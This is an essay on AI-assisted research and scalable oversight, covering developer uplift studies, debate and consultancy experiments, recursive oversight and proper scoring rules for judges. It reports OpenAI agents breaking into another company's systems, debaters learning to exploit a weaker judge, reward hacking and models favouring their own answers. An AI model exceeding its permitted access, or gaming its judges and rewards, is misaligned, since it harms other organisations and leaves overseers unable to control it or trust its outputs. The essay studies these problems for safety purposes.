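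These developers had chosen the tasks, cared about the projects and saw how every task turned out. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so however much they cared, they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken the other way. The AI may also have made the work feel faster by making it less tiring. METR paid them by the hour, so working slowly didn't reduce their earnings.

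METR (2026) tried to update the result with a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones.

| Developers | Effect of AI on time per task | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the original group, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

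METR considers the later figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI helped. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put more people off.

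AI has improved a lot since then. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, with help from one of two AIs. Those with the newer one, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Everyone did the same task with a randomly assigned AI, so nobody had to estimate their own speed.

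So AI users today may be right that AI makes them faster but still be wrong about how much. In a survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, which METR thinks may be because they had the earlier mistake in mind.

A company that asks users whether its AI saved them time can't assume the answers are accurate, even from users who badly want to save time. A programmer can tell that a piece of code crashed, but to know whether the tool is worth using, they would have to know how the week would have gone without it.

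### Companies that depend on AI research

AI companies are now users of this kind too, because they rely on AI to help build their next models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report, measures how much coding agents speed up the company's research. According to The Rundown AI's summary, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents finished 46% of the assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the increase may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

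The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Agents worked 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day checking that work would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of it.

Researchers can't check everything, so they need to know where AI agents tend to fail. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. A researcher who knows this can reasonably review the first kind of work quickly and spend more time on the second.

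OpenAI's researchers still step in when agents are working. An OpenAI report from September 2026 found that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one intervention. People also decided which ideas and results to pursue. In interviews for the November report, researchers criticized the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop", so they are still critical of the agents they depend on.

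Mistakes can get through anyway, and later work may depend on them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong plus or minus sign had undermined one argument and other work that relied on it. It also revised 14 others that day. People can at least point to the faulty line in mathematics, whereas a flawed experiment on how to train a model may just produce a slightly worse model without anyone knowing why.

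The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined how people could evaluate such research when AIs do it, particularly alignment research, which aims to make AIs behave as people intend. He separates judging the output from judging the process that produced it. A reader can look for errors in a paper, for example, or ask whether its author is competent and was trying to get the right answer. With human colleagues, people rely heavily on evidence about the process. They have less of this evidence for AIs, which may have learned to produce whatever earns a good evaluation, so they have to examine the output more closely.

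How well people can evaluate an AI's research depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith thinks evaluation is easiest when success means raising a number, such as a benchmark score. Ordinary experimental science is harder to evaluate, but people have a good record of judging it. Conceptual research is the hardest, because people can often do little more than think about the argument, and experts already disagree about which existing alignment research is good. He therefore suggests automating experimental research first and using it to test and improve methods for evaluating the rest.

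### Wanting to be right and wanting to move on

Carlsmith's argument is mostly about whether people can judge the research, but they also have to want to take the time. A team that builds on an AI's findings has a strong stake in their being right, because errors will make its next model worse. But the team may also have promised results by the end of the month, which would give it a reason to spend less time checking.

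Suppose an agent proposes a new way to train the company's next model. The team thinks there is a 5% chance that the proposal has a serious fault, which would mean a loss of 100 units of value for the team. Repeating the agent's experiment would catch 80% of such faults, so the check is worth 4 units on average. The work uses resources worth 1 unit, so the team will check if it would lose less than 3 units from the delay. If a rival is about to launch and the team would lose 5 units from the delay, it will skip the check, even though it would bear the whole loss from a fault itself.

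The team in this example may be making the best decision for itself, and it isn't being careless or dishonest. But if the fault would also harm people outside the company, the check could be well worth the effort when everyone's interests are counted, and the team would still skip it.

In the case described so far, the team gains nothing from approving a faulty proposal, but it does lose by waiting. Often, though, the people who get an idea into the next model get credit immediately, while a fault may appear a year later in another team's work. They also have a stake in approval, and may prefer not to repeat an experiment that could get the idea rejected.

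OpenAI has had reasons to slow down, but its expensive machines are a constant reason to get on with the next experiment. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in early September 2026, the company described how AI was speeding up its research, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers and called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily. The company had paused some of its training that summer after its agents broke into another company's systems. In August it also restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons. Within a week, the computing power devoted to Astra-class models in the training work it tracked fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI concluded that computing power will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses" when new controls arrive.

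A team's wish to be right and its wish to move on conflict most over safety research. If an agent says that a new method makes training faster, the team has good reason to check and will soon see whether it does. But a mistaken claim that a monitoring system catches deceptive behavior may go unnoticed until the system fails in use, and accepting the claim lets the launch go ahead.

A company could leave such decisions to people who gain nothing from a quick approval. Outsiders are more independent, but they depend on the company for information. In October 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the recent acceleration. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to The Rundown AI, so readers can't fully check that judgment.

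## What stakes do judges have in debate and recursive oversight?

Anyone who supervises an AI that knows more than they do depends on it for information, much as outside reviewers depend on an AI company. Researchers have proposed getting help from other AIs, either by having two of them argue or by splitting a hard question into parts. These proposals describe in detail how to reward the AIs but hardly discuss how to reward the judge.

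### Rewards for the debaters

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), is a contest between two AIs:

1. Both AIs see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A judge, usually a person, reads the exchange and picks the winner.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

Suppose someone asks two AIs where to go on vacation. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought about passports, but only has to decide whether that reply settles the matter.

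In principle, short debates can settle very large questions. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one AI says how many primes there are below a large number, and another disputes the count. The first then gives a count for each half of the range, and its opponent picks the half that contains the mistake. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, which takes about 20 rounds for a range of a million numbers. The judge then only has to check whether that number is prime.

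Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If it is, a debater does best by telling the truth, because its opponent gains by exposing anything false.

The judge in a debate gains nothing whichever AI wins. Irving and colleagues suggest instructing judges to choose the AI that "said the most useful true thing", and largely rely on the judges to try. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) turns debate into a mathematical game in which the judge is a fixed procedure with no payoff. One debater's payoff is the chance that the judge accepts a claim, and the other's is the chance that the judge doesn't.

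Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear, or fail to follow a long argument. They suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to better judges, improving the instructions and teaching people to judge. None of these changes what a judge stands to gain or lose.

But a judge's stake could determine what the debaters learn, because competition gives them a reason to expose each other's lies only if the judge rewards them for it. Suppose two AIs are debating whether an AI system is safe to launch, and the judge is a manager who gets a bonus if it launches. The rules let both debaters give the same answer. If the manager always picks a debater that says "safe", however strong the case against it, both will learn to say "safe" and neither will gain by pointing out a danger.

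### Judging a story from quotations

To test debate, researchers need questions that the debaters can answer but the judge can't. Several teams have used difficult questions about science-fiction stories and had the judge choose between one right and one wrong answer. The debaters can read the whole story, while the judge sees little or none of it.

The first two experiments found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 MTurk workers 90 seconds with each story. Workers did better when they also saw quotations that a writer had picked out, but adding a written argument for each answer didn't help. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the team added counterarguments and gave judges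 up to five minutes, but the arguments still didn't help. (Arguments for both sides didn't help the fact-checkers in the Google DeepMind study either.)

In later experiments, judges couldn't open the story at all. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, as debaters and judges. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. They meant consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, where a person judges an unreliable expert without hearing from an opponent.

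In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) paired AI debaters and consultants with human and AI judges. As they selected for more persuasive arguments, the AI judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy.

| Experiment | What human judges earned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents if correct | No gain from arguments |
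| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | A bonus or penalty that depended on correctness and confidence | No significant gain from arguments |
| Michael and colleagues | An hourly wage, and a place on a leaderboard | 84% with debate, 74% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | A flat $35 an hour | 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy, 60% unaided |

Debate worked better in the experiments that paid judges by the hour than in those that paid them for accuracy. The tasks also differed, so this doesn't show that paying for accuracy did harm. Parrish and colleagues' judges could search the story themselves, whereas the later judges depended on the debaters for every quotation. A debater who reveals evidence the judge lacks helps the judge under either pay scheme.

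The judges paid by the hour also had something at stake. Michael and colleagues ranked their judges on a leaderboard. Khan and colleagues kept 21 of their 30 judges after a trial, based on how often they agreed with each other and how well they explained their choices. Judges who wanted to stay had a reason to be careful, but perhaps also to pick the answer they expected other judges to pick.

Michael and colleagues' leaderboard also deducted 0.05 points for each extra round, to discourage judges from continuing until they had seen the whole story. In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, before the debaters could respond. The penalty may have contributed to this, although some judges may just have been impatient or overconfident.

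### A change in the judges' pay

Partway through their two-round experiment, Parrish and colleagues changed how they paid judges. At first, a judge who expressed full confidence earned 60 cents if right and lost 60 cents if wrong, and a judge who declined to answer earned 15 cents. Under this scheme, judges earned the most by declining whenever they were less than 60% sure.

The judges were more confident than the researchers had expected. Some said they avoided declining because they didn't like to appear indecisive. The researchers therefore raised the payment for declining to 20 cents and cut the reward for a confident right answer to 45 cents, with a 55-cent penalty for a confident wrong one. Answering now paid off only for judges who were at least 75% sure.

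Judges declined to answer 20–26% of the time under the new scheme, up from 7–8%. When they answered, they were right 82–83% of the time, up from 78–81%, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. So the change made them more cautious without clearly making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Even the extra caution may not have come from the money. The researchers didn't randomly assign judges to the two schemes. When they changed the payments, they also told judges that knowing when to decline was a key part of the task, and promised not to disqualify anyone for declining often.

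This is the closest any of these experiments came to testing the effect of a judge's stake. None randomly gave some judges more to gain from a correct verdict than others, and none used judges who needed the answer.

### Judges who already have a view

A judge may also start out believing one side. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or skeptical views judged claims about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9% overall, while consultancy reduced it by 1.3%.

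Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. They first asked people about a general claim, such as whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. People then chose between two more specific statements. Next, they either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy acting as a consultant, and then chose again.

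| Judges' starting belief | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Mistaken | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |
| All judges | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate helped most when people started with a mistaken belief, but those people still did worse than chance, and the debate group as a whole ended only a little above 50% accuracy. The debate group also had more room to improve because it started out less accurate than the consultancy group. Consultancy raised people's confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without making them more accurate.

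Few of these judges had much reason to want their beliefs to be true. Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people were unlikely to have strong opinions, and paid the judges by the hour. The COVID-19 skeptics in the other experiment may have had more pride or political loyalty invested in their answers. Neither experiment shows whether debate would change the mind of a manager who would lose a bonus by admitting a mistake.

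Majority voting, one of Irving and colleagues' remedies, seemed to help. When Carro and colleagues took the majority verdict from groups of three people who had read the same debate, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Discussing the debate in a group didn't make people more accurate. Voting cancels only mistakes that the judges don't share, so three managers with the same bonus would offer little more protection than one.

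### When a critic makes the judge check less

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) also tested whether a weaker AI can judge a stronger one, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. Another copy of that model acted as a critic, saying whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct.

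The consultancy version had no critic. Unlike the consultants in the earlier experiments, the proposer defended an answer it had chosen itself, which makes the comparison fairer.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had done their own checking.

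| Debater and judge | Change in score with debate (points) | Judge did its own checking: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairs, mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers, which training on their verdicts would then reward. For the first pair, though, the gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions.

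In the last two pairs, the judge often summarized what the critic had said instead of testing it, much as a person might stop checking when a colleague seems to have done it already. But these judges had no wage to protect or effort to save in the human sense, so the pattern isn't evidence about incentives. The critics in those pairs were also no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, so careful checking might not have helped much. Five pairs are too few to separate the two explanations.

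Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. A company that wants accurate labels could therefore ask for one independent critique, as long as the critic is better than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims.

### Answers built from other answers

Other proposals have people work with AIs to answer or judge questions that would be too hard for them alone. In iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, the process works like this:

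1. A person takes a question that is too hard to answer directly and breaks it into easier ones.
2. The current AI answers the easier questions.
3. The person combines those answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The developer trains the AI to produce the combined answer by itself.
5. The improved AI helps the person with harder questions, and the process repeats.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares debate with two other methods. In factored cognition, a person divides a difficult task into pieces small enough to solve in a manageable time. In the other method, the developer also trains models to take over the person's work of splitting questions and combining answers.

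Recursive reward modeling, which Jan Leike and colleagues also proposed in 2018, applies a similar idea to judging work:

1. The developer uses RLHF to train AI assistants on tasks that people can judge unaided.
2. The assistants help people judge a harder task. For a long scientific report, for example, one might check the citations while another reruns the statistics.
3. The developer uses these assisted ratings to train an AI on the harder task, and that AI can then help people judge something harder still.

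In both methods, each overseer relies on answers from the level below. Small error rates then add up. Suppose an overseer combines ten answers, and each has a 2% chance of containing an error that nobody detects. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

**1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%**

Cutting the undetected error rate from 2% to 0.5% reduces the chance of at least one error among the ten answers to about 5%. If each of the ten depends on ten more, the chance of at least one error among the 100 answers at the lowest level is about 87% at the 2% rate and 39% at the 0.5% rate.

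An error at the bottom doesn't always ruin the final answer, because it may concern only a detail or draw attention by contradicting another answer. Errors may also cluster, in which case more final answers would contain none, but some would contain several. Even so, long chains need much more reliable checking than a single answer.

### Checking an answer or passing it on

Overseers who need answers from the level below have a stake from use if they lose something when the final answer is wrong. The possible loss has to be large enough to justify the effort of checking. If people discover only a fifth of wrong final answers, and the overseer loses nothing from the rest, the loss from each discovered error has to be five times as large as it would if people discovered them all.

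Dividing the work can weaken the incentive further. If 100 people each check one of 100 answers, someone who catches an error saves the final result only if the other 99 answers are right. If the others don't check and 2% of their answers are wrong, all 99 will be right only 14% of the time, so the loss would have to be about seven times as large to make checking worthwhile. This is less of a problem for a single overseer responsible for the whole result, because catching one error makes it more valuable to catch the rest.

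But an overseer who mainly wants the next level to accept the work has a reason not to question an answer from below, because doing so takes time and may leave the overseer with nothing to hand in. Passing the answer on is easier if errors rarely come to light or the overseer can blame whoever supplied it. Needing an answer therefore motivates people to check it only if they also face consequences when it is wrong.

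In amplification, models can also copy the overseer's habits. If people combine answers without checking them, models trained to imitate those people will probably do the same. Irving and colleagues suggest training the model that asks the questions to expose inconsistencies in the answers, which would reward at least one participant for finding errors. A developer could also plant wrong answers at lower levels and reward overseers for catching them.

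Chains of supervision become less reliable as the AI gets stronger relative to its supervisor. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games. Debate did best when AIs supervised each other in a chain, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised AI became stronger.

### Paying for an honest probability

A judge who reports a probability gives the next level of oversight more information than one who just says yes or no. But the wrong payment rule can encourage judges to exaggerate. Suppose a judge is 80% sure that an answer is right, and the developer pays $1 times the probability the judge gave to the outcome that turns out to be true. Reporting 80% earns an average of 68 cents (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but reporting 100% earns an average of 80 cents.

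A strictly proper scoring rule is one under which people expect their best score only if they report what they believe. Michael and colleagues used the logarithmic rule, which scores a judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. For a judge who is 80% sure, it works out like this:

| Probability reported | Score if the answer is right | Score if it is wrong | Average score |
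|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 80% | −0.32 | −2.32 | −0.72 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 | −1.34 |

Reporting 80% gives the best average score. The scores are all negative, but a developer can add a fixed payment to each one without changing which report is best.

Even a small payment of this kind makes answering honestly the judge's best strategy, provided the judge has no other stake in the verdict. But it may not be enough to get the judge to read the debate carefully. If careful reading would take a judge from 50% to 80% sure, their average score would rise by 0.28. That is worth 28 cents at $1 a point, which hardly pays for half an hour of reading, and about $14 at $50 a point.

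Judges also have to understand the scoring rule. Khan and colleagues showed their judges a quadratic score during training, and the judges misread it. Scoring also requires someone to learn the right answer eventually, as with golden questions or a forecast. Peer prediction avoids that requirement but can reward judges for making the same mistake.

### A supervisor who needs reasons

Paying the supervisor for accuracy can also affect what the supervisor asks of other people. Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, analyze a supervisor who collects forecasts from several experts. Their mechanism works as follows:

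1. Experts arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports, and give the supervisor a probability. They may also explain it.
2. After each report, the supervisor states their own probability.
3. Once the outcome is known, the supervisor receives a logarithmic score for each of those statements.
4. Each expert's pay depends on how much their report improved the supervisor's score.

Experts' reasons are valuable because experts often rely on the same information. Suppose a supervisor starts at 50%, and two experts each say that an event is 80% likely. If the experts rely on independent evidence of equal strength, the supervisor should move to about 94%. If they both read the same article, the second report adds nothing and the supervisor should stay at 80%. Without reasons, the supervisor can't tell which case applies. Moving to 94% when 80% is correct lowers the supervisor's average score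 from −0.72 to −0.89.

The supervisor therefore gains from getting experts to explain themselves. But explaining takes effort, and an expert who gives only a probability can change the supervisor's belief just as much and earn just as much. Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by having the supervisor commit in advance to ignore any report without reasons. They prove that there is then an equilibrium in which experts honestly report both their beliefs and their reasons. In an equilibrium, nobody can expect to do better by changing only their own behavior.

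The supervisor's stake gives them a reason to promise to ignore unexplained reports, but it also makes that promise hard to keep. Once an expert has given a useful probability without explaining it, ignoring it hurts the supervisor's score. If experts expect the supervisor to use the probability anyway, they have no reason to explain it. An organization might have to enforce the rule, for instance with software that hides unexplained reports from the supervisor.

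The result is a mathematical proof, not an experiment, and it assumes that people reason perfectly and that the supervisor gains only from accuracy. If the supervisor also earned a bonus when the forecast was favorable, experts might earn more by supplying reasons for optimism than by telling the truth.

### What could an AI judge have at stake?

Training can give an AI judge something similar to a stake, even though the judge doesn't earn wages or use the product it approves. A model rewarded for correct verdicts learns to behave more like a judge who gains from being right, which is the closest equivalent to a stake from pay. An agent that has to build on another agent's code, and is rewarded only if the finished program works, has something like a stake from use.

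Rewarding a model in training differs from paying a person, who works for a reward they expect to receive. Training rewards change how the model tends to behave, and after training it may get no reward for its verdicts. Whether it still checks carefully then depends on what it learned, including any shortcuts that earned rewards.

A developer could also accidentally give a reviewer a stake in approval. If the model that writes code and the model that reviews it are trained on a shared reward for positive reviews, both learn to get code approved. Separate rewards remove this problem, but the writer can still learn to fool the reviewer.

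Carro and colleagues describe two 2026 studies that bear on this risk. In one, training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on math problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, Zachary Kenton and colleagues compared debate training with ordinary training on an AI's feedback. They found that debate training led to less reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted.

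An AI judge can favor one side without being rewarded for it. In a 2023 study, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that strong AI judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. They also identified "self-enhancement bias", a tendency for models to favor their own answers.

This bias resembles pride, but it doesn't show that a model has a stake in its own answers winning. A model may rate its own style as clearer, or may repeat the reasoning that led to a mistake and so accept the mistake again. Its answers may also be better than the alternatives, in which case preferring them is correct. To separate these explanations, researchers need to know which answers are right. They could also test whether the preference disappears when another model rewords the answers without changing their content.

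Models aren't always lenient when they judge closely related models. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, Opus 4.5 tended to reject correct answers from Opus 4.6 when it saw them without any argument. The Qwen and Gemini judges tended to accept too many answers from stronger models in their own families. The experiment had no judges from other families for comparison, so it can't show whether the relationship affected the judgments.

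AI judges can also give up a correct answer just because other judges disagree. Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss debates, with some instructed to hold a true belief about the subject and others a false one. Judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the researchers required a consensus, the minority's rate rose to 54% and the panels became less accurate. Panels of seven judges drawn from several models improved from 58% to 64% through discussion.

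Using different models may matter most in recursive oversight. If one model writes the answers at every level and also checks them, it may approve the same mistake each time. More copies would then catch few additional errors, even if the developer rewarded every copy for being right.
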